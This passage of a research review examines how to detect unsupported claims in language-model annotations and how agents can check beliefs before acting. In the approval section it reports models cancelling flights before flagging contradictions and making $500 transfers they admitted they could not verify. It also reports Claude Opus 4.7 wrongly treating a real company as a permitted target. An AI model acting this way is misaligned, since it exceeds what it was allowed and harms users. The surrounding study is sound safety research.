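| | Unsupported | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,035 | 1,549 | 2,584 |
| Not flagged | 171 | 4,166 | 4,337 |
| Total | 1,206 | 5,715 | 6,921 |

The checker was right in 1,035 of its 2,584 flags, a precision of 40%. It flagged 1,035 of the 1,206 unsupported claims, a recall of 86%. The matching was approximate, so some apparent mistakes may come from the matching rather than the checker.

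### Why most flags can be false alarms

The checker wrongly flagged only 27% of the supported claims, but there were almost five times as many supported claims as unsupported ones. If r is the recall, f the share of supported claims that the checker wrongly flags and π the share of claims that are unsupported, then:

```
precision = r·π / (r·π + f·(1 − π))
```

Precision therefore falls as errors become rarer, even if the checker stays the same. With r at 86% and f at 27%, checking 10,000 claims would give:

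| Claims that are unsupported | Errors found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.4% (as in the study) | 1,495 | 2,238 | 40% |
| 5% | 429 | 2,575 | 14% |
| 1% | 86 | 2,683 | 3% |

The rate of 17.4% was high because the researchers checked only answers that another detector had already flagged. If one claim in a hundred were unsupported, even a much better checker that caught 95% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 5% of supported ones would have a precision of only 16%.

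A stricter threshold for flagging claims helps a little. When Mulakkayala and colleagues flagged only the claims that the model rated least likely to be supported, precision rose to 46% and recall fell to 79%.

A detector can also rank claims very well and still produce many false alarms. Researchers often measure ranking with the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct case. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.976 on a set of conversations with only 12 errors. But the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was just 0.522.

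A false alarm wastes about a minute if a person reviews the flagged entry, but it damages a correct record if software deletes or rewrites the entry. In the RAGTruth experiment, the automatic repair changed 83.5% of the answers in which people had found nothing wrong.

### Requiring a quotation

Another approach is to make the annotator quote the source for every claim. A program can then check that the quotation appears in the source, and a model or a person can check that it supports the claim. In the example, the annotator might quote "the door behind it is shut". The entry passes the first check because the quotation is in the source, but it should fail the second because the quotation contains nothing about a lock.

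Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 models on 222 medical questions. Each model received sections of clinical guidelines and had to support every claim with words copied from them. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether the quotations were sufficient. In a sample of 70 cases, it agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. The table shows the percentage of claims that passed each check for six of the models:

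| Model | Quotation exists | Quotation fully supports the claim | Support found after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Most failures of the second check were beliefs that added a detail missing from the quoted source. For example, Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about starting low-dose aspirin in the twelfth week. The sentence it quoted recommended the aspirin but didn't mention when to start.

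Many of these claims had support elsewhere in the guidelines (last column). For Opus 5, a further search found support for about three-quarters of the claims that had failed. An insufficient quotation is therefore weak evidence that a claim is unsupported, though it does mean a reader can't verify the claim from the quotation alone. Telling the models that quotations had to support every point of a claim improved most of their results but didn't eliminate the gap.

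Checking that a quotation matches its source is easy to make more reliable. *RIGOURATE* (2026) numbers the sentences of a source and has models cite the numbers, so they can't misquote. Checking whether the quotation supports the belief still takes judgement. For *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026), which collects facts about plants and animals, the author manually checked whether 100 quotations justified the recorded values.

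Asking a model for a reason as well as a quotation doesn't ensure that the annotation is correct either. In *Large Language Models as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had models mark errors and propaganda techniques in texts, copy out the exact words and explain each label. They checked a sample by hand and found that 49.5% of the annotations were completely correct, with a higher rate of 56.5% for reasoning models. Skilled crowdworkers did about as well.

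Quotations are also less informative in a dialogue, where the evidence may be a single "yes". The annotator would have to quote the question too, and the checker would still have to decide what the "yes" meant.

### A second model as judge

A judge reads the transcript and the annotation and gives its own verdict, ideally with a reason and the words it flags. It should flag "locked" in the example. But if the annotator inferred "locked" from "shut", a judge built on the same model may make the same inference. In the search-task study, the models judged their own annotations. People checked the flags in only one dialogue, where between 73% and 88% were right.

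The evidence on models judging their own output is mixed. In the medical test, Zhang and colleagues found no sign that their judge favoured its own answers. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) gives more cause for concern. It introduces TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 model-written answers to questions about supplied documents, which several people labelled. A judge based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a few worked examples in its prompt, had an F1 score of 0.69 against the human labels and 0.93 against labels from a model. The model's labels probably came from the same Claude model, since their accuracy was identical to that of the judge without examples. If so, the higher score mostly shows that a model agrees with itself.

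Using a different model should help if the two models make different mistakes. Tanaka and colleagues had three models summarise the same Japanese news articles and found that hallucinations in one model's summaries were largely independent of those in the others'. But models that hallucinate independently may still miss the same errors when they act as judges.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges on two older sets of news summaries. Each model agreed with the human labels 86% to 89% of the time. The two models agreed with each other but not with the human label on about 9% of the summaries. Two people reviewed some of these cases and sided with the models in 71% of those from one dataset and 87% of those from the other.

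The models may well have been right in many of these cases, but the procedure favoured them. The two reviewers, both authors on the study, could see the models' reasons, and the study of AI scribes by Fox and colleagues suggested that people readily agree something is an error when someone else points it out. When the reviewers disagreed, a majority vote decided the case, and the models had two of the five votes.

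Judges also vary in strictness. Mulakkayala and colleagues had three models judge the same 916 answers. People found unsupported content in 81% of the answers, while the judges found it in 91% to 99%. After automatic rewriting, one judge still objected to 65% of the answers and another to 98%. But all three ranked the repair methods in the same order, so judges may be more reliable for comparing annotators than for estimating how often each one errs.

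The wording of the judge's question can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Just Ask Jev*, replacing a general question with one about faithfulness to the source raised the AUC on RAGTruth from 0.79 to 0.88. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) also gives the judge examples of errors that people have marked in other models' summaries of the same article. A researcher could do the same with dialogues by having people check one model's annotations, then giving the results to the judge when it checks another model's annotations of the same dialogue.

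### Sampling several answers

A model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. Semantic entropy, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) credits to a 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues, measures this variation in meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the steps. The researcher runs the same prompt several times and groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together only if each entails the other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is:

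```
H = −Σ p_k · ln(p_k)
```

Suppose ten runs on the searcher's reply produce "locked" six times, "shut" three times and "no change" once. A shut door needn't be locked, so the first two answers form separate groups. Entropy for ten samples ranges from 0 to 2.30. Here it is 0.90, which is a reason to check the entry. If all ten runs produce "locked", the entropy is 0 and the entry looks safe.

Such repeated errors are common. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) sampled ten answers per question from a small Llama model and found that about 12% of its hallucinations were identical in all ten samples. *Semantic Energy* (2025) found that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that a model repeated with the same meaning were wrong. *HACK* (2025) found more of these confident errors when it made sampling less random.

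Sampling would probably have caught DeepSeek-V3's three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. It seems less useful for the search task, where many errors may come from a habit, such as reading a belief into every "yes". Rewording the prompt between runs might expose some of these habits. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when someone rephrases the question from errors that recur whatever the wording, and rewording would reveal only the first kind.

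Sampling can also raise false alarms. If half the runs record the colour of the box and half record the door, the answers differ in meaning even though all are correct. Comparing each field separately would reduce this problem.

### Attention and internal activity

Some detectors examine the model's computations instead of its text. They often use attention, the mechanism that controls how strongly each earlier word influences the next one. If a model's attention is mostly on its own recent words and hardly at all on the transcript when it writes "locked", it may have made up the lock.

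A model has many attention components, called heads. A detector trained on one model often fails on another because the informative heads are in different places. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared two models with the same layout and found almost no correlation between matching heads (0.04). Their detector treats words as points in a network and attention as the links between them, and it is designed so that the order of the heads within a layer doesn't matter.

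LEMON was trained on five open models and tested on a sixth, with each of the six held out in turn. Its average AUC on RAGTruth was 0.694, compared with 0.598 for a method based on the probability the model assigned to each word. Three other detectors did little better than chance, which is 0.5. LEMON added only 6% to 8% to the time a model took to write its answer. It also produces a score after every word, so it could be used to stop an annotator in the middle of an entry.

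An AUC of 0.694 is still low, and would lead to many false alarms if errors were rare. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. RAGTruth has human labels for only some of the six models, so another model labelled the rest, and the results partly measure agreement with that model.

Outsiders can't read the attention of closed models such as Claude or GPT. They could run the finished annotation through an open model and examine that model's activity, but Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium* that this replaces the original signal with a different one. Sources can also be too long for these methods. When Chen and colleagues tried ReDeEP, another attention-based detector, on TRIVIA+, it couldn't process 14% to 22% of the answers for this reason.

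### Rebuilding a passage from its label

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, proposes a test that needs no human labels. If a model has labelled a passage as negative, the researcher asks it to write many new negative passages with a similar topic and style. Software then measures how close the new passages are in meaning to the original. The test rejects the label if the original is less similar to the new passages than 95% of passages written from that label would be.

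The test is valid only if the model recovers the right label from the passages it wrote, at least 90% of the time in Hansen's experiments, and if passages written from different labels are distinguishable. These conditions rule out most cases in which a labelling error and a writing error cancel out, but a model that confused positive and negative in both steps would still pass.

Hansen tried the method with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on five financial texts. All five labels for simple sentiment passed, though the label for an extract from a bank's annual filing passed narrowly, with a similarity of 0.623 against a threshold of 0.620. In a further test, the model labeled whether each text discussed a certain topic, and one of its ten answers was wrong. The method rejected that answer, but also two of the nine correct ones. Hansen acknowledges that the method is conservative.

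The method suits labels that describe a whole passage. It also rejected a sentiment label for a sarcastic online discussion between several people, which is reasonable because even a human would struggle to give that thread one label. It would probably not help with the locked door, because most of a dialogue would stay the same whether the door was locked or merely shut. Passages written from the two labels would therefore be hard to tell apart.

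### Human audit and benign hallucinations

All these methods depend on people to establish what counts as an error, and a single person isn't very accurate. After two rounds of training, the annotators who labelled TRIVIA+ were right about 77% of the time individually, and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. Chen and colleagues therefore started one round of labelling with two annotators per sentence and added more, up to six, when the annotators disagreed.

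Tanaka and colleagues describe a careful audit of 1,938 sentences. Annotators read the news article first, then three summaries of it in random order, without knowing which model had written which. They marked every questionable passage before deciding what kind of error it was. For a dialogue, reading the transcript first also lets the auditor form an opinion before seeing the model's. An audit should also include randomly chosen entries that no detector flagged, to find missed errors and to supply the checked sample required for a statistical correction.

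Auditors may agree that a statement isn't in the source but disagree about whether it matters. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a "benign" category for hallucinations that clearly go beyond the source but are supported by world knowledge, common sense or logic, so that a reader would accept or even welcome them. Unwanted hallucinations contradict the source or are supported by neither the source nor the facts. Debatable cases are labelled "questionable".

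The benchmark contains 660 summaries by ten models. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled the summaries independently and then discussed their disagreements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement in the first round was sometimes as low as 0. After discussion, it was 0.748 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations, 0.679 when benign cases counted as consistent, and 0.58 when "questionable" was added as a third class.

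Counting benign hallucinations can change how models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but tied for seventh when benign and questionable ones counted too.

In a search dialogue, an entry saying that the door has a handle would probably be benign, but an entry saying that the door is locked would not, because common sense isn't enough to tell whether it is. What counts as benign depends on what a reader finds acceptable, though, and an agent that plans to open the door may need to know for certain that it has a handle.

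### What benchmark scores measure

The best detector on FaithBench had a balanced accuracy of about 58%, where guessing gives 50%. Bao and colleagues deliberately chose summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, so the result shows that detectors struggle with difficult cases but does not show that they are useless in general.

How the errors came about matters too. Chen and colleagues ran the same methods on several benchmarks. The table gives precision and recall in percent for a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge, a sampling method called SelfCheckGPT, and a small model trained on labelled examples:

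| Benchmark | Origin of the errors | Judge | Sampling | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | A model wrote wrong answers on request | 78.3 / 87.2 | 88.0 / 85.8 | 99.9 / 99.3 |
| RAGTruth | Models made them while answering | 48.2 / 85.6 | 21.3 / 91.9 | 64.4 / 70.0 |
| TRIVIA+ | Models made them while answering | 60.1 / 82.1 | 62.9 / 72.8 | 58.1 / 77.2 |

The trained detector is almost perfect on HaluEval, probably because the deliberately wrong answers a model writes have a recognisable style. None of the methods does nearly as well on errors that arose naturally. Sampling is close to worthless on RAGTruth, where the published figures imply that flagging every answer would have given a precision of about 18%.

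Checking is less accurate when the source is long. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, the F1 score on TRIVIA+ was 0.71 for sources under 1,000 characters and 0.62 for those over 5,000. The sampling method with the same model fell from 0.74 to 0.51. The dialogues in the CReST corpus average about 1,700 words, which puts them in the long group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so newer judges may do better.

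The labels in a benchmark can also be wrong. Many benchmarks compare a model's answer with a reference answer and count a mismatch as a hallucination. According to *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), most of the resulting errors are correct answers labelled as hallucinations. The search-task study had a similar weakness, because it counted a reasonable inference as unsupported if the ground truth left it out.

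A score can change greatly with the unit a benchmark uses to mark errors. Belikova and Rykov give an example in which the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether that unit is the character, word, name or sentence. They conclude that scores from different benchmarks are comparable only when the tests are very similar.

### Beliefs about other minds

Names, numbers and dates are the easiest parts of a claim to check, because a program can search for them. The repair system of Mulakkayala and colleagues rejects any rewritten claim that contains a number, date or name missing from the source. A similar rule would catch an annotation that puts the searcher in room 7 when nobody has mentioned room 7. But it would miss the error in "the searcher is in room 2" if the director had only asked the searcher to go there.

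A belief usually can't be checked by searching the source for particular words. For example, Gemma recorded that the searcher knew where the platform and the cubicle were because someone had said "yes". To check this entry, a judge has to decide which question the "yes" answered, whether it expressed agreement or only meant "I'm listening", whether agreeing that there is a cubicle means knowing where it is, and whether the other person understood the reply that way. A judge that got each of these four steps right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all four right only 66% of the time.

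The checker must also track whose belief each entry describes. If the director describes a blue box in the corner, that is good evidence of what the director believes, but not of what the searcher believes. A method that shortens the entry to "there is a blue box in the corner" and finds those words in the transcript would approve the entry for either person.

More evidence doesn't always settle the question. A video can show whether a door opens, but not what the searcher thought before trying it. Atasoy and colleagues chose to study news summaries partly because checking them requires no interpretation, which makes hallucinations easier to detect. Of the detector results above, only the hand check of the judges on one search dialogue tested beliefs attributed to speakers in a dialogue, so accuracy on that task could be considerably lower.

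People can still label beliefs fairly consistently when the rules are clear, as the two annotators in the Lego study by Zhu and colleagues did. The five questions that Li, Gatt and Poesio used to annotate misunderstandings could also serve as a check. Before accepting an entry about what the searcher understood, a judge would have to point to the words in which the searcher responded to the director's description and linked it to a particular object, and "okay" alone would rarely be enough.

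## Checking a belief before acting on it

If the searcher says only "okay", checking the transcript cannot show whether they have moved to room 2. An agent doing the director's job can get evidence before anyone acts on a guess, by asking the searcher or by looking through a camera if it has one. But every check takes time, and an agent that questions everything may never finish the task.

### Marking where each belief came from

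To decide what to check, an agent has to know which of its beliefs are guesses. It can keep a written list that gives the origin of each one. "Observed" means that the agent's own sensors or tools showed it, "reported" means that a person or document stated it, and "inferred" means that the agent worked it out. After the agent tells the searcher to go into room 2, the list might look like this:

| Belief | Origin | Evidence |
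|---|---|---|
| The searcher heard the instruction | Reported | They said "okay" |
| The searcher is in room 2 | Inferred | They said "okay" |
| The right-hand door of room 2 leads to room 4 | Reported | The map |
| Room 4 has a blue box | Reported | The map |

Without the middle column, all four entries look equally certain. The map counts as a report because someone drew it, and in the search task it showed three blue boxes that didn't exist.

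*Belief-State Engine* (2026) goes further and keeps a record outside the language model, where people can inspect the probability assigned to every possible state. The record might give room 2 a 70% chance and room 3 a 30% chance. Few systems keep such complete records. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found that agents often log their sources or tool calls, but that the tools for linking those logs to individual claims and memories remain fragmented.

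### CoBel-World's belief language

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, built a system called CoBel-World for agents that do household tasks together in a simulation. Each agent writes its beliefs in a small symbolic language. If Alice sees Bob holding a banana, she records:

```
Alice BELIEVE Bob HOLD banana
```

If Bob tells her that he found an apple in the bedroom, she records:

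```
Alice BELIEVE Bob BELIEVE apple IN bedroom
```

The second form keeps Bob's report separate from Alice's own beliefs, but the language has no way to mark whether Alice saw something or predicted it.

The agents also predict each other's plans and send a message only when their beliefs or plans seem to conflict. Compared with the strongest earlier systems, CoBel-World cut communication by 64% to 79% and completed tasks 4% to 28% more efficiently. The belief language contributed only a little to this improvement. Teams using GPT-4o averaged 52 steps to finish a set of tasks with the full system, 55 when they wrote their beliefs in ordinary prose, and 68 without the part that updates and predicts beliefs. A written belief list also halved invalid actions in the bomb-disposal game, but neither experiment measured how many beliefs were unsupported.

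CoBel-World still produced some unsupported beliefs. In one case, Alice wrote that she was exploring the office and would carry objects to the bed. The system recorded, in symbolic notation, that Bob now believed that Alice believed the bed was in the office. Nothing in her message indicated that the bed was there, but the notation made the mistake look precise.

In another case, Bob predicted that food would be in the kitchen and planned to look there. The researchers call this a hallucination because nothing in the task makes food more likely to be in the kitchen, but elsewhere they describe the placement of objects as realistic, so the guess may have been fair. Looking in the kitchen would have tested the belief. The guess would have done more harm if Bob had told Alice that the food was there.

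### Finding the beliefs an action depends on

Before sending the searcher through the right-hand door, the agent should list what has to be true for the instruction to work. The searcher must be in room 2, and the door must lead to room 4. The agent should check the origin of the "room 2" entry in its own record as well as the entry itself. The origin is listed as "inferred", so the agent should ask.

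The evidence must also bear on the object and state that matter for the action. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) scores agents on this and doesn't count earlier searches that fail this test. If the searcher described their surroundings two minutes ago, they were describing room 3, and the description may not fit where they are now. *Prefix Executability* (2026) applies a similar check to whole plans and rejects any plan that uses a piece of information before a step has collected it.

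These checks are easiest in software, where a program can look up many of the facts. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) studied programming agents that try to open missing files or import things that don't exist. Of 4,398 recorded runs, 44% contained at least one such error. When an agent recovered, it typically took three extra steps.

Their tool identifies what each proposed action requires and checks those requirements without running anything. For example, an agent might write a script that imports `DVC` from the package `dvc`. The tool locates the package, finds nothing called `DVC` in it, and warns the agent. If it can't determine whether a requirement holds, it lets the action through.

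On 2,508 actions, the tool caught 72% of the errors, and 94% of its warnings were correct. The best language-model judge caught 53% of the errors, and 69% of its warnings were correct. The judge took about 18 seconds per action, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for the tool. After a warning, agents fixed at least 95% of the faulty actions. On 79 tasks where such errors had occurred, the warnings cut running time by 15.8% without reducing the number of tasks solved.

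The 94% figure depends on a test set in which more than half the actions were errors, compared with about 8% in the recorded runs. If the tool wrongly flagged correct actions as often in those runs as it did in the test, only about 52% of its warnings would be right. The real figure is probably higher, because the correct actions in the test were hard cases that had at first looked like errors.

A quick check can also catch invented details. *ToolGate* (2026) tests conditions before and after each tool call, and the most common error it caught before a call was a made-up parameter, such as the ID of a file the model had never looked up. The searcher's location is harder to check because no program can look it up, so the agent has to get it from a camera or a person.

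### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent. With the symbols from the earlier cost model:

```
c < q × m × L
```

Here c is the time the check takes, q the chance that the belief is false, m the chance that nobody would otherwise catch the error in time, and L the loss that the check would prevent. Suppose q is 0.3, m is 0.5 and a trip through the wrong door wastes 60 seconds. The expected loss is 9 seconds, so a five-second question is worth asking. If the wrong door wastes only 20 seconds, the expected loss is 3 seconds, and the agent should give the instruction without asking.

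The rule assumes that the check is reliable and that the agent will change its plan if the belief turns out to be false. If the right-hand door were the best choice from either room, asking would waste five seconds no matter how unsure the agent was.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery address that an agent stored sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably send routine documents there without checking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. The memory is equally reliable in both cases, so the agent can't decide what to do from a confidence score alone.

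They also prove that higher stakes don't always justify a check. Suppose a belief has a 30% chance of being false, a check costs 1 point and is right 90% of the time, and dropping the action costs 10 points. If nobody else would catch the error, their formulas give these results:

| Loss if the agent acts on a false belief | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 16 points | Act without checking |
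| About 16 to 187 points | Check first |
| Above about 187 points | Don't act |

The belief still has a 4.5% chance of being false after the check confirms it. That is too high when an error would be disastrous, so the agent should decline to act or find a more reliable check. *CAPTURE* (2026) proves a simpler rule for asking questions. If an error carries a loss of 1, an agent should ask when its chance of being wrong exceeds the loss from asking plus the chance that the answer is wrong.

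The researchers built their rule into a gate called AMV-Guard, which decides whether an agent should act, check or decline. They tested the core of it on 100 simulated app tasks, each with correct and with outdated memories:

| Policy | Harmful actions | Tasks completed | Average cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 19.0% | 35.5% | 0 |
| Check everything | 6.3% | 11.0% | 5.6 |
| Fixed checking rule | 8.4% | 30.5% | 2.7 |
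| AMV-Guard | 7.9% | 28.0% | 2.1 |

Checking everything prevented the most harm but also blocked almost half of the safe actions. AMV-Guard blocked far fewer safe actions, though it completed slightly fewer tasks than the simpler fixed rule. The researchers had trained the gate on another simulation, where it let through every safe action and no harmful ones. Agents still caused harm in 7% of those runs because they sometimes misunderstood the task, which checking their memories couldn't prevent.

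*Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) tested which beliefs an agent should check when every check uses a step. Its method, EnvProbe, prioritizes beliefs that matter for the task, that the next action depends on, that are old, or that the agent reports being unsure about. In simulated tool-use tasks with GPT-4o mini, 43% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end with EnvProbe, compared with 31% when it checked at regular intervals.

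Ignoring the agent's own uncertainty raised this to 49%, probably because the agent was often confident in beliefs that were wrong. But the agent completed 8.2% of tasks, down from 20.5%, because it spent more steps checking. For spatial beliefs, such as where objects are and whether doors are open, EnvProbe beat regular checks by only 4 percentage points. One of the paper's tables gives a higher accuracy for never checking, though those figures may come from different runs.

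### Asking a person

If the agent has no camera, only the searcher can tell it which room they are in. Early chatbots rarely asked for this kind of information. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) used 300 conversations in which an expert (a teacher, supporter or persuader) talked to someone. They had GPT-3.5 write each of the expert's turns, given the conversation up to that point. Its replies were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to ask a clarifying or follow-up question or to acknowledge what the other person had said. In the emotional support conversations, the human supporters asked for clarification in about 3% of their turns, and GPT-3.5 never did.

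A prompt designed to close this gap made GPT-3.5 ask follow-up questions in 42% of its turns, above the human rate of 28%. Clarifying questions, which ask what the other person meant, rose only to about 1%.

Newer models differ widely in how often they ask for missing information. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran 300 sessions of office tasks with a missing detail and a simulated user who could supply it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2 was on average 43% of the way through the task and Sonnet was 50%.

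That was often too late. In a separate experiment, the researchers supplied the missing detail at set points. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on one set of tasks:

| When the agent got the detail | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

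A late answer about the input was worse than no answer, perhaps because it disrupted work the agent had nearly finished. Some of these groups were small, and the missing details were instructions rather than facts about the surroundings. But the result probably applies to the search task too. The agent should ask where the searcher is before choosing a door, because an answer after that comes too late to keep them from getting lost.

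The wording of the question matters too. A searcher in either room would probably answer "Ready?" with another "okay", but the answer to "Have you gone through the left-hand door yet?" would tell the agent which room the searcher is in. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), models tend to ask safe, generic questions unless a signal rewards them for reducing uncertainty.

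In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models choose questions by estimating how much each possible answer would improve the final decision, then subtracting a penalty for asking. They tested this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 settings, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each setting. The models kept asking questions for longer when making a diagnosis worth 10 points than when guessing an animal worth 1 point.

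The method did worse when the penalty for each question was higher. In one test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. The method estimates the value of a question from the model's own probabilities, which were less accurate for diagnoses than for animals. If the model were wrongly certain that the searcher is in room 2, the method would assign no value to asking.

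Questions also take a person's attention. Shaikh and colleagues note that a system that constantly checks its understanding can be irritating. If one person supervises several tasks, answering one agent's questions leaves less time for the other tasks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that an agent can save that attention by first looking for the information on its own, though a long search also has drawbacks.

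### Approval before irreversible steps

Requiring a person's approval is a simple safeguard for steps that no one can undo, such as a bank transfer. The software should enforce this, because models don't seem to become more careful when a mistake would do more harm.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of simulated tasks. In each pair, one task was safe to carry out and the other contained a single change that made it wrong to continue. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Models held back correctly about as often when they could change something (58.5%) as when they only had to report information (61.8%).

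Seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that they lacked the tool needed to verify $500 transfers, then made them anyway. In tasks where the warning appeared during the work, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen it. More evidence wouldn't have helped in those cases, but forcing the agent to stop might have. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and their successors may do better.

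The request for approval should also state the belief behind the action. For example, the model could write, "Take the right-hand door. This assumes that you are in room 2, which I inferred from your 'okay'." The searcher could then spot the mistake at once. A similar message would have been useful in Anthropic's security exercises, where Claude Opus 4.7 assumed that a real company was a permitted target.

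People may still approve actions without reading them, as doctors may when they sign AI-drafted notes. A person who approves fifty harmless steps is likely to approve the next one too, so it makes sense to require approval only for the few irreversible actions.

### Confirming the result

An action can also fail without an error message. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested ways for agents to edit program files. When an agent specified the location by line number and the file had shifted by one line, the edit damaged the file in 99.1% of cases. Edits that quoted the surrounding text usually failed with an error instead, so the agent could tell that something had gone wrong.

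Similarly, the searcher's "okay, I'm through" confirms that they went through a door, but not that they reached room 4. The agent should ask a question whose answer would differ if its belief were false, such as whether the searcher is now in an office or a hallway. Until it has an answer, the agent should keep the entry "the searcher is in room 4" marked as inferred.

Agents sometimes fail to check a belief even when the information they need is available. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent that gave the user a wrong final answer because it overlooked a "pending" status on the page. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that benchmarks count an irreversible action as correct if it completes the task, even if the belief behind it later proves to be out of date.

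Continuous checks can raise false alarms. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), agents wrote programs for playing video games and listed the assumptions behind each rule. If the game contradicted an assumption at least three times, and more often than it confirmed it, the program stopped using the rules that relied on it. In the game Seaquest, programs dropped rules this way in 21% of episodes where nothing had changed. A more sensitive trigger would have caught more real changes but also raised more false alarms.

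### Checks that repeat the mistake

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of false beliefs. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of false beliefs get past both. If they always miss the same ones, 20% still get through, as they would with one check.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verify Before You Commit* that when a model reviews its own beliefs, its separate attempts often share a hidden assumption, so a majority vote can reinforce it. For example, five copies of the director model might all take "okay" to mean that the searcher has moved. Their method, SAVER, has the model reason from several different starting points, then looks for unsupported steps and repairs them before the agent uses the conclusion. They report more faithful reasoning, but they tested small models on question answering and fact-checking, where mistakes had no effect outside the test.

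Checking something directly usually gives more independent evidence than asking for a second opinion. StateMirror had an advantage over the language-model judges partly because it checked the actual files, while the judges worked from a summary. But the new evidence must come from a different source than the old. If the agent doubts that room 4 has a blue box and looks at the map again, the map will still show the box, just as it will still show the three boxes that don't exist. The agent can only learn that a box isn't there from someone who looks into the room.
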